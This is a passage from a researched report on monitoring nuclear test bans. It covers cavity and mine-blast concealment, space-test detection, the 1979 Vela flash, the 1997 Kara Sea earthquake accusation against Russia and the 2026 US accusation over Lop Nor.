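- **P and S waves:** Nuclear explosions usually produce weaker high-frequency S waves, relative to their P waves, than mine blasts do. A single chemical charge may look much the same as a nuclear explosion, so this helps mainly with ripple-fired blasts.
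- **Infrasound:** A surface blast sends low-frequency sound through the air, while a deep, contained explosion sends much less. Comparing the sound with the seismic waves could show how much of the explosion took place underground.
- **Satellite images:** The pits that produce the largest blasts take years to dig and are easy to see from space. A strong signal from a place with no such pit would need another explanation.
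- **Radioactive gas and inspection:** Radioactive xenon or argon-37 would undermine the cover story, and inspectors could look for a deep shaft or chamber that the mine had no reason to dig.

### Collapses and blasts that were hard to identify

Mines also produce seismic signals when they collapse. In 1995 two collapses, one in the Urals and one in Wyoming, at first looked like explosions because their surface waves were weak compared with their body waves. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) lists them among the few events that needed special study. Seismologists have since developed a reliable way to identify a collapse from the direction of the first ground motion, which is opposite to an explosion's because the rock moves inwards. A tester therefore could not easily pass an explosion off as a collapse. It would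 also be hard to use a real collapse as cover, since nobody can predict exactly when one will happen.

Local monitors can also mistake other events for blasts. One March, probably in 2013, seismic stations in the Kuzbass recorded an event near the Bachatsky coal pit as an industrial blast. The mining company told TASS that it had not blasted there that night. If the company was right, another kind of event was misclassified as a mine blast, which is the mistake a tester would hope for. It could have been a natural or mining-induced earthquake, since the area had such earthquakes, including one of magnitude 6.1 near the same pit in June 2013.

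### Declaring large explosions

The treaty encourages states to report chemical explosions above 300 tonnes, but reporting is voluntary. The treaty also lets states ask each other about a puzzling event before anyone requests an inspection. Since the late 1990s the US Geological Survey has published the times, places and magnitudes of American mine blasts that seismic stations detect. Russia and China have provided information on some very large blasts.

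These reports give analysts known examples to compare with later signals. They are less useful for catching a small test, because a state could claim it was a chemical explosion below 300 tonnes, which it would have no reason to report. The treaty doesn't require states to report larger blasts either. Reports would be more convincing if outsiders could check that a declared explosion was purely chemical.

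Neutrino detectors might provide such a check. A kiloton of fission releases about 10²⁴ neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, while chemical explosives release none. In *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield*, Benevides Rodrigues, Bowden and colleagues (2026) calculate how large a detector must be to show that an explosion involved little or no fission. Their detector would record neutrinos striking hydrogen nuclei during the 10 seconds after the explosion.

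Such collisions are rare, so the detector has to be large enough that a forbidden amount of fission would probably produce at least one. If a given fission yield would produce three detections on average, the chance of recording none is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. A detector that records none therefore rules out that yield with 95 percent confidence. The smallest yield it can rule out grows with the square of the distance and shrinks as the detector's mass increases.

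| Explosion | Detector mass | Distance | What seeing no neutrinos would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | About 10 tonnes | About 20 m | Not entirely nuclear |
| 10 tonnes | About 10,000 tonnes | Up to hundreds of metres | Not entirely nuclear |
| 1 kiloton | About 2 tonnes | Up to 100 m | Not entirely nuclear |
| 1 kiloton | About 10,000 tonnes | A few kilometres | Not entirely nuclear |

Stricter limits require larger detectors. To show that fission supplied no more than 1 percent of a 10-tonne explosion, the team calls for a detector of 1,000 tonnes or more at about 10 metres. That seems high, because scaling from the first row of the table gives about 250 tonnes.

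A cavity would not weaken the neutrino signal, so the method is attractive for ruling out a decoupled test under a declared mine blast. By the same scaling, a detector of about 200 tonnes could rule out 1 kiloton of fission from 1 kilometre away. But the mine's operator would have to let monitors install and run the detector, and nobody has yet observed neutrinos from a nuclear explosion. An American project is building a mobile detector of about 1 tonne, which would have to be within about 70 metres of the explosion to rule out the same yield.

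The method cannot search for undeclared tests or enforce the zero-yield standard. Even ruling out a fission yield of 1 kiloton from 100 kilometres away would require a detector of more than a million tonnes. Ruling out a fission yield of 1 kilogram from the closest practical distance would require a detector of about 500,000 tonnes, more than twice the mass of the largest suitable detector now under construction.

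## Tests in space, at high altitude and over remote ocean

An explosion far above the ground produces almost no seismic waves, so the tester doesn't need a cavity, earthquake or mine to hide them. In 1958 the Geneva experts discussed ways to detect explosions above 30 to 50 kilometres. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, they recommended none of them, because nobody had enough experience of explosions that high. In the spring of 1959, Killian told President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that a state could apparently test a device up to 300 million kilometres away, twice the distance to the Sun. He said satellites might detect such a test, but the tester might shield the device from them. The US State Department's Office of the Historian published the record of this meeting as *Memorandum of Conversation*.

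### What an explosion gives off in a vacuum

A nuclear explosion heats the bomb's materials to about 10 million degrees, and matter that hot radiates mainly X-rays. Near the ground, the surrounding air absorbs the X-rays and becomes a fireball, which produces light, heat and blast. Space has no air to absorb the X-rays, so the explosion causes no blast and gives off little visible light. Most of its energy escapes as X-rays, and gamma rays and neutrons escape too.

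This radiation travels through empty space without loss, so it weakens only by spreading out. At a distance r, the energy E covers a sphere of area 4πr², and the energy reaching each square metre of a detector is

F = E/(4πr²)

A detector's maximum range therefore grows with the square root of the explosion's yield. Satellites could detect a 1-megaton explosion about 32 times as far away as a 1-kiloton one. For the same reason, a shield that stops 99 percent of the X-rays reduces the X-ray detection range only to a tenth.

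Explosions closer to the Earth produce other signals. Their X-rays make the upper atmosphere glow, and the Earth's magnetic field traps electrons from the explosion. *Memorandum From Panofsky to Killian* (1959) reported that ground stations could detect even a low-yield, unshielded explosion 100,000 kilometres away by its direct light and by this glow. Panofsky's working group thought that a tester could prevent the glow by hiding the X-rays, but would find it hard to hide the direct light. Another problem was that only one ground station might have a clear line of sight to an explosion between 50 and 200 kilometres up.

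### How far a cheat would have to go

American, British and Soviet specialists met in Geneva in the summer of 1959 to design a detection system for high-altitude tests. The Soviets accepted almost all of the American position, including its assessment of shielding, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The Americans expected the Soviets to reject only one technique, a ground-based radar that might also have gathered intelligence on Soviet missiles.

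The US Defense Department was less confident in the plan. With *Letter From Gates to Dillon*, Thomas Gates, then the deputy secretary of defense, enclosed a study of what the proposed satellites could do. Under the study's standard, a reliable detection needed at least two independent kinds of measurement. By that standard, the system might detect a 1-megaton explosion out to 100,000 kilometres and possibly a million, but a 1-kiloton explosion only out to 10,000. That gap is about what the square-root rule predicts.

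Farther out, only X-rays would be strong enough to detect. According to the study, a shielded 1-megaton device could be detected out to about 100 million kilometres. That is less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so a tester could hide a test behind the Sun. A tester could also use the Moon to block the X-rays, or fire during a natural burst of X-rays from the Sun, much as an underground test could be hidden in an earthquake. The department concluded that the United States should not yet agree to a ban on tests at very high altitudes.

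In May 1960 the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency presented three possible systems to senior officials. The figures below come from another record published by the Office of the Historian.

| System | Time until it could operate | Cost | Distance a tester would need to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus: two satellites that detect trapped electrons | 9–12 months | $100 million | Beyond about 15,000 miles (24,000 km) |
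| Far Earth: six satellites 60,000 miles (97,000 km) out | 18 months | $200 million | Beyond a few million miles, depending on yield |
| Advanced: satellites around the Earth and the Sun | 5 years | $1.1 billion | Tens of millions of miles |

The officials agreed that a test just beyond the reach of Argus would cost about $20 million. A government panel had estimated in July 1959 that digging a cavity for a 10-kiloton test would cost $2 million to $4 million, so testing in space was already the more expensive way to cheat. Each new detection system would raise the cost further, because the tester would need a larger rocket.

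The tester might also learn little. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, said that a test some ten million miles away would reveal only the yield, but John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, expected future instruments to send back more. Kistiakowsky also pointed out that the rocket might fail. Officials considered inspecting rocket launches and tracking them by radar, so that monitors could look for the preparations instead of the explosion.

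### The Vela satellites and the 1963 ban

In 1960 the Defense Department wanted a treaty that initially banned tests only below an altitude of 30 to 50 kilometres. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 also banned tests in space, although the United States had not yet launched the first satellites built to monitor such a ban. The negotiators were therefore relying on how they expected the satellites to perform, and perhaps on how little a state would gain from such an expensive test.

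The first two Vela satellites went up in October 1963, within days of the treaty's entry into force. Time's *Nuclear tests sentries in orbit* describes them as 20-sided and about 1.2 metres across, each with 12 X-ray detectors on the outside and instruments for gamma rays and neutrons inside. They orbited about 97,000 kilometres up, above the natural radiation belts that would have interfered with their detectors.

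Time reported that an X-ray detector above the atmosphere could pick up a nuclear explosion 200 million miles (320 million kilometres) away, but did not give the yield. If that range was for 1 megaton, the range for 1 kiloton would be about 10 million kilometres, or 26 times the distance to the Moon.

The two satellites orbited on opposite sides of the Earth so that the planet would rarely block the view of both. Their spacing also made the Moon less useful as a hiding place. When the satellites were farthest apart as seen from the Moon, the Moon would have hidden a device from both only if the device was directly behind it and within about 7,000 kilometres of its centre. A tester could have waited until the satellites appeared closer together, but later launches made such moments rarer.

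According to ExplorersWeb's *Exploration Mysteries*, Vela satellites recorded the first evidence of gamma-ray bursts in 1967. These brief, intense flashes come from far outside the solar system. In its study, the Defense Department had asked whether nature could produce a short pulse of X-rays like a bomb's. The bursts showed that nature does produce short pulses of gamma rays, which supported the department's insistence on more than one kind of measurement.

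### Reading the double flash

The early Vela satellites looked for tests in space. Velas launched from April 1967 onward also carried optical sensors, called bhangmeters, pointed at the Earth to detect explosions in the atmosphere. A bhangmeter uses a silicon photodiode to measure how the brightness of a flash changes over time. It starts recording when the light is bright enough and brightening fast enough.

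A nuclear explosion in air flashes twice. Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, explain the sequence:

1. X-rays from the bomb heat the nearby air to about a million degrees, and the fireball brightens as it grows.
2. The growing fireball cools. Its outer edge is a shock front that blocks light from the hotter gas inside, so the fireball dims.
3. The shock front cools further and becomes transparent. Light from the interior escapes, and the fireball brightens again before it fades.

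The second flash lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99 percent of the light energy. Lightning and other natural events can match either the brightness or the timing of this pattern, but none is known to match both.

The timing also gives the yield, because a larger fireball takes longer to develop. A standard formula for explosions in the lower atmosphere puts the second peak at

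t = 42 × Y^0.44 milliseconds

with Y in kilotons. The second peak comes after 42 milliseconds for 1 kiloton and after about 320 for 100 kilotons.

The United States later put bhangmeters on its missile-warning and Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites. GPS has about 30 satellites, so several have a view of any given place at once. Analysts can check one satellite's record against another's, which they could not do in 1979.

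### The flash of 22 September 1979

At 00:53 Universal Time on 22 September 1979, both bhangmeters on the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. The light dipped after 5 milliseconds and peaked again after 53. These times correspond to a yield of about 1.7 kilotons by the formula above. The light was too weak to trigger a third sensor, which was meant to locate explosions, so the possible area was several thousand kilometres across.

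No other satellite recorded the flash. Two other working Velas and two missile-warning satellites were in orbit, but they may not have had the right area in view, and thick cloud covered much of the region. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reports that in October a CIA-sponsored panel of scientists found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

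The White House then appointed its own panel of eight scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Panofsky, who had studied the detection of space tests 20 years earlier, was a member. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". One member said afterwards that the panel had first put the odds at four to one in favour of an explosion and ended at four to one against.

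Its main reason was a mismatch between the two bhangmeters. One was more sensitive than the other, but both should have recorded the same changes in light from a distant source. Whenever one returned to an earlier reading, the other should have done so too. The readings followed this pattern during the first flash but not the second, which suggested that the light came from something close to the satellite, where the sensors had slightly different views. The panel proposed that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors.

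### How well the panel's objection holds up

Wright and De Geer argue that an ageing satellite could have caused the mismatch. A bhangmeter normally cancels out background light, such as sunlight reflected from the Earth, but stops doing so once a flash triggers it. The satellite rotated every 64 seconds, so the background could change during a recording and distort its later part. The distortion usually began after roughly 100 milliseconds, but in tests after September 1979 it sometimes began after 10 or 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2. Distortion that began early could have affected the recording of the second flash but not the first.

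The panel compared the signal with those of 12 earlier nuclear explosions and said that none had shown such a mismatch between the two sensors. But it cut off each earlier record at the point where the background began to interfere, so the comparison left out the part most likely to show a mismatch. A French test in 1974 produced a similar one between two Vela sensors after about 100 milliseconds. A memory fault on Vela 6911 also erased the second half of every bhangmeter recording between July 1972 and March 1978, so nobody had a recent, complete recording of a nuclear explosion from both of its sensors.

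The meteoroid explanation also has problems. Solar panels covered 24 of the satellite's 26 sides, and only the six panels next to the sensors could have sent debris into their view. Most debris from an impact on a solar panel flies straight out from the surface, which would have carried it away from the sensors. Nobody has published a model in which a cloud of debris produces the recorded double flash.

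The panel also compared the flash with the "zoo", about 100 unexplained signals that Vela satellites had recorded. Wright and De Geer found none in which both sensors recorded a double flash with the right timing and brightness. That is a strong argument, but their statistical one is weaker. They calculate that a zoo signal had a 0.017 probability of being similar in brightness to the 1979 flash and lasting over 100 milliseconds, and conclude that this should happen once in 5,000 events. But 0.017 means once in about 59 events, so 83 signals should include one or two. The flash's total length is better evidence, because it lasted 380 milliseconds and no zoo signal lasted more than about 300.

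The nuclear explanation also needs some special assumptions. The first flash rose more slowly than in the French test. Computer models can reproduce this if several tonnes of material surrounded the device, as might happen on a barge, but no low-yield test has provided data to check that effect. Nor can anyone show that background light distorted this recording. Even so, the optical record favours a nuclear explosion, though it doesn't prove one, because a known fault in an old satellite is a simpler explanation than debris that happened to imitate both flashes with timings that gave consistent yields.

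### Sound in the ocean

An explosion at the sea surface also sends sound into the water. The US Naval Research Laboratory assigned 75 people to study recordings from underwater microphones, and in June 1980 it sent the White House a report of several hundred pages, which is still secret. In the second part of *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) reconstruct the report's findings largely from a letter by Alan Berman, the laboratory's research director.

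Three microphones near Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic, recorded a sharp pulse at 02:43. The laboratory estimated that the sound had travelled about 10,000 kilometres. At 1.5 kilometres per second, that takes 111 minutes, which puts the explosion at 00:52, almost exactly when the satellite recorded the flash. The pulse came from the south-south-west, but De Geer and Wright show that sound from near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands could have reached Ascension from that direction by reflecting off an undersea ridge near the South Sandwich Islands.

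The close match in time is weaker evidence than it seems. The laboratory estimated the distance from how much the pulse had spread out as it travelled, and a 10 percent error in that distance would shift the estimated time of the explosion by 11 minutes. The laboratory also inferred that the explosion was over water 10 to 20 metres deep, but the sea between the Prince Edward Islands is 50 to 200 metres deep.

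The two sides disagreed about how strong the signal was. The Ruina panel called it weak and counted 176 signals above the background in 156 hours, more than one an hour. If such signals were common, finding one at about the right time would mean little. Berman wrote that the pulse was 25 decibels above the noise, or about 300 times as powerful, and that his team had found nothing like it in the 30 days before or after. De Geer and Wright suggest that the panel and the laboratory may have been describing different stations, or different arrivals of the same sound. If Berman is right, the recordings are strong evidence of an explosion, but outsiders cannot check his account until the government releases the recordings.

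### Iodine in sheep

The best evidence of fallout came from Australian sheep. Nuclear explosions produce iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days and builds up in the thyroids of grazing animals. Lester Van Middlesworth, at the University of Tennessee, had been testing thyroids from a Melbourne slaughterhouse for years. In a sample from 22 October 1979, he counted about 300 more gamma rays than background at iodine-131's main energy.

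The background in that energy range was about 4,400 counts. Because he had to measure it both with and without the sample, the expected random variation in the difference was

√(2 × 4,400) ≈ 94 counts

The excess was therefore about 3.2 standard deviations, which would occur by chance roughly once in 1,000 measurements. When Van Middlesworth measured the same sample again nine months later, the excess had gone, as expected if it came from iodine-131.

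The location also fits, because wind records suggest that a cloud from the Prince Edward Islands could have passed over south-eastern Australia on 26 September, when about 5 millimetres of rain fell on land where sheep grazed. De Geer and Wright looked for a civilian source of the iodine and found no realistic one.

The Ruina panel nevertheless had reason to be cautious. Van Middlesworth at first thought he had found no iodine-131, and changed his mind only in February 1980. He later put the excess at six standard deviations, while an Energy Department scientist put it at one. They agreed on 3.1 only in February 1981, months after the panel reported. The amount was tiny, at most about 2 picocuries per gram, compared with 100 to 1,000 after some French tests in the Pacific. De Geer and Wright reviewed other possible detections of fallout in the southern hemisphere, including several false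 alarms, and found none that confirmed the sheep results. Australian stations that sampled air near the ground found no iodine-131, and more than a month of air sampling by the US Air Force found no conclusive evidence of fallout, according to TheCollector's *The Vela Incident*.

Investigators searched many other kinds of records for signs of an explosion, so they were likely to find some coincidences. A radio telescope in Puerto Rico, for example, detected a disturbance in the upper atmosphere that had a one-in-50 chance of occurring at random, but the Naval Research Laboratory rejected a connection. The iodine is better evidence because it has few possible sources and fits a specific path of wind and rain. Together with the double flash, it makes a low-yield nuclear test the most likely explanation.

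### Hiding the tester instead of the test

No one has been held accountable for it. The location of an underground test usually identifies the tester, because few states could test secretly on another's territory. But a ship can carry a device into international waters and leave before anyone arrives. The double flash doesn't help identify the tester either, because its timing depends on the yield and not on whether the energy came from fission or fusion.

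Wright and De Geer note that histories of the event most often name Israel as the tester, possibly working with South Africa. Both had joined the 1963 treaty, while France and China had not, so whether the explosion broke the treaty depends on who carried it out. De Geer and Wright do not try to identify the tester, because they consider most claims about responsibility ambiguous or poorly documented. The *Editor's Note* to their 2018 article calls for governments to release their records and for a joint international review, which would first decide whether the event was a nuclear test and then try to establish who was responsible.

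Doubt can also suit a government that does not want a confrontation. In January 1980 a US National Security Council paper listed three possible public positions on the flash, including stressing that nobody could say whether it was nuclear. The paper shows that a tester may escape consequences even if the monitoring works, as long as the evidence leaves other governments room for doubt. It does not prove a cover-up, and American agencies searched hard for evidence.

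A similar test today would leave much less doubt that an explosion had occurred. De Geer and Wright cite calculations that a 1-kiloton explosion 50 metres above deep water would put as much sound into the ocean's deep sound channel as 10 to 50 kilograms of explosive set off inside it. An International Monitoring System station off Chile has detected 34-kilogram charges set off near Japan, 16,300 kilometres away. The treaty's member states could examine such recordings themselves, along with data from the infrasound and radionuclide stations.

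Identifying the tester would still require other evidence, such as ship movements, intercepted communications or radioactive debris that revealed the bomb's materials. A remote site only partly hides who was responsible, because few states can build a nuclear device and carry it to a distant ocean. In 1979 that was enough to cast suspicion on Israel and South Africa, but not to prove that either was responsible.

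## The 1997 Kara Sea earthquake and the accusation against Russia

In August 1997 the US government complained to Moscow that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon on Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. The signal that prompted the complaint came from a small earthquake under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. American officials took 11 weeks to withdraw the claim, and even then would not call the event an earthquake.

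### Activity at the test site

American intelligence was already suspicious of Novaya Zemlya that summer. Russia had not tested there since October 1990 and had signed the CTBT in 1996, but satellite photographs showed crews lowering equipment into the ground and running cables from the holes to nearby buildings. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) quotes an intelligence analyst who called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for earlier tests. The Air Force Technical Applications Center sent a plane downwind of the site on the 14th and found no trace of a nuclear explosion.

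Russia told Washington that it was carrying out weapons experiments without nuclear fission. Satellites cannot easily distinguish such work from a nuclear test. In *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, Sykes (1997) points out that subcritical experiments, which the treaty permits, probably need much of the same equipment as a nuclear test. The United States carried out two subcritical experiments in Nevada that year, after rejecting a suggestion that it invite international observers.

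Russia's public statements did little to dispel the suspicion. A spokesman for the atomic energy ministry told Bellona (1997), an environmental group, that work at the site complied with the treaty, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya* reports that the ministry denied any activity there. The spokesman correctly placed the event under the Kara Sea, but gave its magnitude as 1 to 2, far below anyone else's estimate.

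### Where the event was

The event occurred at 02:11 GMT on 16 August. ARCESS, the array in northern Norway that was best placed to record it, was out of service for repairs. Stations at Norilsk in Siberia and in Norway, Sweden and Finland sent data to the prototype International Data Centre, which the Pentagon had set up in Arlington, Virginia. About an hour after the event, the centre's computers located it at sea.

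Analysts at NORSAR, Norway's seismic monitoring centre, then worked with Russian colleagues to refine the location. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues, 1997) gives the coordinates below. The distances are measured from a small Soviet nuclear explosion of August 1984, using the location given in *Seismic monitoring of the Barents/Kara sea region* (Ringdal, Kremenetskaya and colleagues, 1998).

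| Estimate | Coordinates | Distance from the 1984 test |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, 16 August | 72.79°N, 57.37°E | About 105 km |
| Reviewed by the data centre, a few days later | 72.65°N, 57.35°E | About 115 km |
| Norwegian and Russian analysts, November | 72.51°N, 57.55°E | About 130 km |

The final error ellipse extended about 10 kilometres from its centre at its longest. That may be too small, because *Comparison of location procedures* (Schweitzer and Kennett, 2002) found that switching from standard global models of wave speed to regional ones moved the event by about 20 kilometres. An error of that size would still leave the event far from the test site.

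The station at Kevo, in northern Finland, provided a simple check because it had also recorded the last Soviet test, in 1990. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, report that the gap between the P and S waves there was about eight seconds longer for the 1997 event. At typical speeds of 8 kilometres per second for P waves and 4.6 for S waves, the gap grows by about nine seconds for every 100 kilometres travelled. The 1997 event was therefore nearly 90 kilometres farther from Kevo than the 1990 test. This calculation doesn't depend on the event's exact starting time.

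### How the alert went wrong

The CIA heard about the event from the Air Force on 18 August and called an emergency meeting of the Nuclear Test Intelligence Committee, a group of about ten specialists from different agencies. According to Smith, the committee discarded the readings from Norilsk and Sweden because it thought those stations were not properly calibrated. Norilsk was the only station east of the event, so leaving it out made the location less certain. The committee concluded that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site.

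The alert sent to policymakers that day left out this uncertainty. It placed the event at the test site and gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test there. Intelligence officials later said they could not explain the error.

Some of the signals had looked to the analysts like those from past explosions. The timing also seemed suspicious, because Soviet testers tended to fire punctually and this event seemed to have happened close to 5 a.m. at the site. But the event occurred at 02:11 GMT, which is 11 minutes past the hour in every Russian time zone, so the timing was poor evidence of a test.

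The National Security Council called a meeting on 20 August. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a complaint, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow delivered another. On 21 August Frode Ringdal, who directed NORSAR, told the Pentagon's nuclear treaty office by fax that the event was "quite confidently located offshore" and at least 100 kilometres from the test site.

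### From a secret alert to a public accusation

A week after the fax, on 28 August, *The Washington Times* reported that officials suspected a Russian test. They had told the newspaper that early data gave "high confidence" in a nuclear explosion of 100 to 1,000 tonnes. The government had also said in a statement that an event "with explosive characteristics" had occurred near the test site.

Sykes found serious faults in the technical case. The data centre had given the event a magnitude of 3.9 by averaging readings from two stations, without allowing for the unusually strong signals that reach Scandinavia from Novaya Zemlya. The Norwegian analysts estimated 3.5. Sykes compared the event with a larger earthquake nearby in 1986 and got 3.25. Converted to yield with the National Research Council's constant for Novaya Zemlya and a slope of 0.75, these magnitudes would correspond to coupled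 nuclear explosions of about 290, 85 and 40 tonnes.

Officials had also told the newspaper that the event's depth was zero, which did not fit an earthquake, but analysts had fixed the depth at zero because they lacked the data to calculate it. The officials also argued that the waves began too sharply for an earthquake, but earthquakes can produce sharp waves in some directions.

By early September, the government's own specialists had changed their minds. Nilsen (1997) reports that a classified Air Force study concluded the event was most likely a small earthquake about 130 kilometres from the test site. The intelligence committee now agreed that the event was at sea and unrelated to the activity on land. British government scientists told the Pentagon on 11 September that the event resembled the 1986 earthquake.

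Senior officials did not correct the public record. The data centre's director had planned to tell a scientific meeting in September that the event was most likely an earthquake, but the Defense Department withdrew permission for the talk. On 17 October Robert Bell, who handled defence programmes at the National Security Council, still said that the event was "more likely than not explosive in nature".

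### The evidence for an earthquake

Richards and Kim used Kevo's records to compare the event's P and S waves with those of earlier nuclear tests. The event's P waves were weaker relative to its S waves than those of the tests, as expected for an earthquake. A Los Alamos study, *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), also used records from Spitsbergen. At frequencies above 4 hertz, the event grouped with regional earthquakes and was clearly separate from nuclear explosions.

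The Norwegian and Russian analysts did not think this settled the matter. They pointed out that the 1990 test, at about 50 kilotons, produced a signal about a hundred times larger than the 1997 event did. At NORSAR, Ringdal and colleagues found that the ratio of P to S waves rose steadily with the size of past nuclear explosions, so a very small explosion might have a ratio similar to an earthquake's. The ratio could also vary greatly over short distances. For one Soviet explosion, it differed by a factor of four between two sensors less than 30 kilometres apart. They concluded that the event's cause "remains unresolved", though they found no convincing seismic evidence of an explosion.

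Their objection weakens the case based on Kevo but does not overturn it. They measured the effect of size between 1 and 3 hertz, while the evidence for an earthquake came mainly from higher frequencies, where the signals at NORSAR were too weak to test. Ringdal, Kremenetskaya and Asming (2002), in *Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination*, found the ratio promising at 6 to 8 hertz but thought it needed careful calibration for each region. Sykes was therefore too confident when he wrote in 1997 that experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada had reached a strong consensus.

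A second event provided more evidence that the first was an earthquake. The Norwegian analysts searched the Spitsbergen records by eye and found a magnitude 2.6 shock from the same place, just over four hours after the first. Several weeks later, recordings from Amderma, a Russian station on the mainland south of Novaya Zemlya, confirmed it. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, and Richards and Kim argued that any aftershock of a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect. Ringdal's group wanted to see several aftershocks but found no others in the following two weeks.

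Some people in Washington suggested that Russia had set off two devices in holes drilled in the seabed, or had fired one at the test site just after the earthquake. The CIA had looked for evidence of an explosion at sea and found no unusual radioactivity, no underwater blast sounds and no drilling. Officials also considered whether a scrapped nuclear submarine had collapsed on the seabed.

Schweitzer and Kennett's later study largely settled the question. They remeasured the arrival times at 23 stations and located the event using two methods. Both put it at least 10 kilometres down, most likely at about 20, which is too deep for a bomb. The result depended heavily on the station at Amderma, about 325 kilometres away, because data from the other stations were not enough to determine the depth. But the records also lacked the repeated pulses that an underwater explosion makes as its gas bubble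 expands and contracts, which counts against an explosion in the water.

### The CIA's outside panel

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked four outside experts to review the case: Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA; the physicists Sidney Drell and Eugene Herrin; and Roger Hagengruber, a vice president of Sandia National Laboratories. Their report was dated 24 October, according to *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000* (Richelson, 2006).

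On 4 November, the CIA published a summary, *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997). The panel agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments on Novaya Zemlya in mid-August, but found that the Kara Sea event was "almost certainly not associated" with them and was not nuclear. According to the summary, experts still could not say with certainty whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion. Herrin had been less cautious in October, when he told Smith that it was an earthquake.

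A White House official said at the time that the cause might have been an earthquake or an underground volcano, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 04 November 1997* (1997). Sykes had already ruled out a volcano because the area had seen no major geological activity, apart from glaciers, for more than 250 million years. RFE/RL reports that Russia demanded an apology, which the White House gave no sign of offering.

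### How well the monitoring worked

The network performed well for an event this small. In *Testing the CTB Regime*, the Arms Control Association compared the event to an explosion of about 100 tonnes, a tenth of the 1-kiloton yield the system was supposed to identify. Richards and Kim argued that monitors could watch Novaya Zemlya down to magnitude 3 or lower. They equated magnitude 3 with an explosion of about 50 tonnes if coupled, or a few kilotons if fully decoupled. Sykes doubted that a tester could achieve full decoupling there, because the islands have no known salt domes.

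Telling whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion was harder than locating it. The most useful records for this came from the Kevo and Amderma stations, which were outside the treaty's network, and the Amderma tapes took weeks to arrive. Only one station in the Norwegian analysts' network detected the aftershock automatically, and the analysts confirmed it only because they already knew where and when to look. Otherwise, a shock that small might have gone unnoticed.

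The CIA concluded instead in its summary that very low-yield tests are hard to identify. That is true of the experiments on land. Nobody reported a seismic signal from them, so seismologists could not check Russia's claim that they involved no fission. But the Kara Sea event was separate, and within hours monitors had enough information to rule out the test site as its source.

### Why the accusation lasted, and what it cost

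Intelligence about activity at the site made a test seem likely before anyone had studied the seismic data properly. A senior Pentagon official told Smith that the activity had left the intelligence community "spring-loaded" to reach that conclusion. But the earthquake could plausibly have coincided with the activity by chance. Sykes counted five small earthquakes on or near Novaya Zemlya in 11 years. If the site were busy for two months a year, an earthquake would coincide with activity there about once every 13 years.

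*The Washington Times* had also reported a suspected Russian test after an event of magnitude 2.4 in January 1996. That report, like the 1997 accusation, cited activity at the test site. The 1996 event was more than 200 kilometres from the site and took place in the Arctic winter, when the Soviet Union had almost never tested.

Sykes believed opponents of the treaty had leaked the 1997 accusation to make the treaty look impossible to verify. The timing suited them, because President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate on 23 September. However, Smith's account of a rushed analysis and a garbled alert explains the original mistake without any such motive. Those errors do not explain why officials kept defending the claim after their own specialists had abandoned it, which some of Smith's sources blamed on distrust of Russia and reluctance to admit an error.

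Monitoring for small tests can lead to false accusations. Van der Vink, Park and colleagues (1998) considered both these and missed tests in *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty*. The Arms Control Association counts about 50 natural events a day larger than the Kara Sea earthquake, so mistaking one in 10,000 for a test would lead to nearly two false accusations a year. Each would make other states less likely to believe a correct accusation later.

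A White House official argued that the case showed the treaty's value, because the treaty would allow consultations and on-site inspections. Consultations might have helped, but an inspection area of 1,000 square kilometres centred on the event would have covered only sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. To inspect the site itself, the United States would have needed evidence about the activity there to justify its request.

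Sykes proposed that the nuclear powers put seismic stations at or near their test sites, share data quickly after a suspicious event, and consider halting subcritical experiments. Such measures could have helped the United States too. On 12 September 1997, an earthquake of about magnitude 4 struck its test site in Nevada while the United States was preparing its second subcritical experiment of the year.

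## The United States accusation over Lop Nor in June 2020

In February 2026 the US government accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, its test site in Xinjiang, and of using a cavity to hide it. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the CTBT. The June 2020 event was so small that its location is still uncertain, unlike the Kara Sea event of 1997, which was large enough for several stations to place it at sea within hours.

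### The charge and the denial

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired the day before. In the speech, published as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and used decoupling to hide them. He also said China was preparing tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He gave the date of only one test, 22 June 2020, and did not give its yield.

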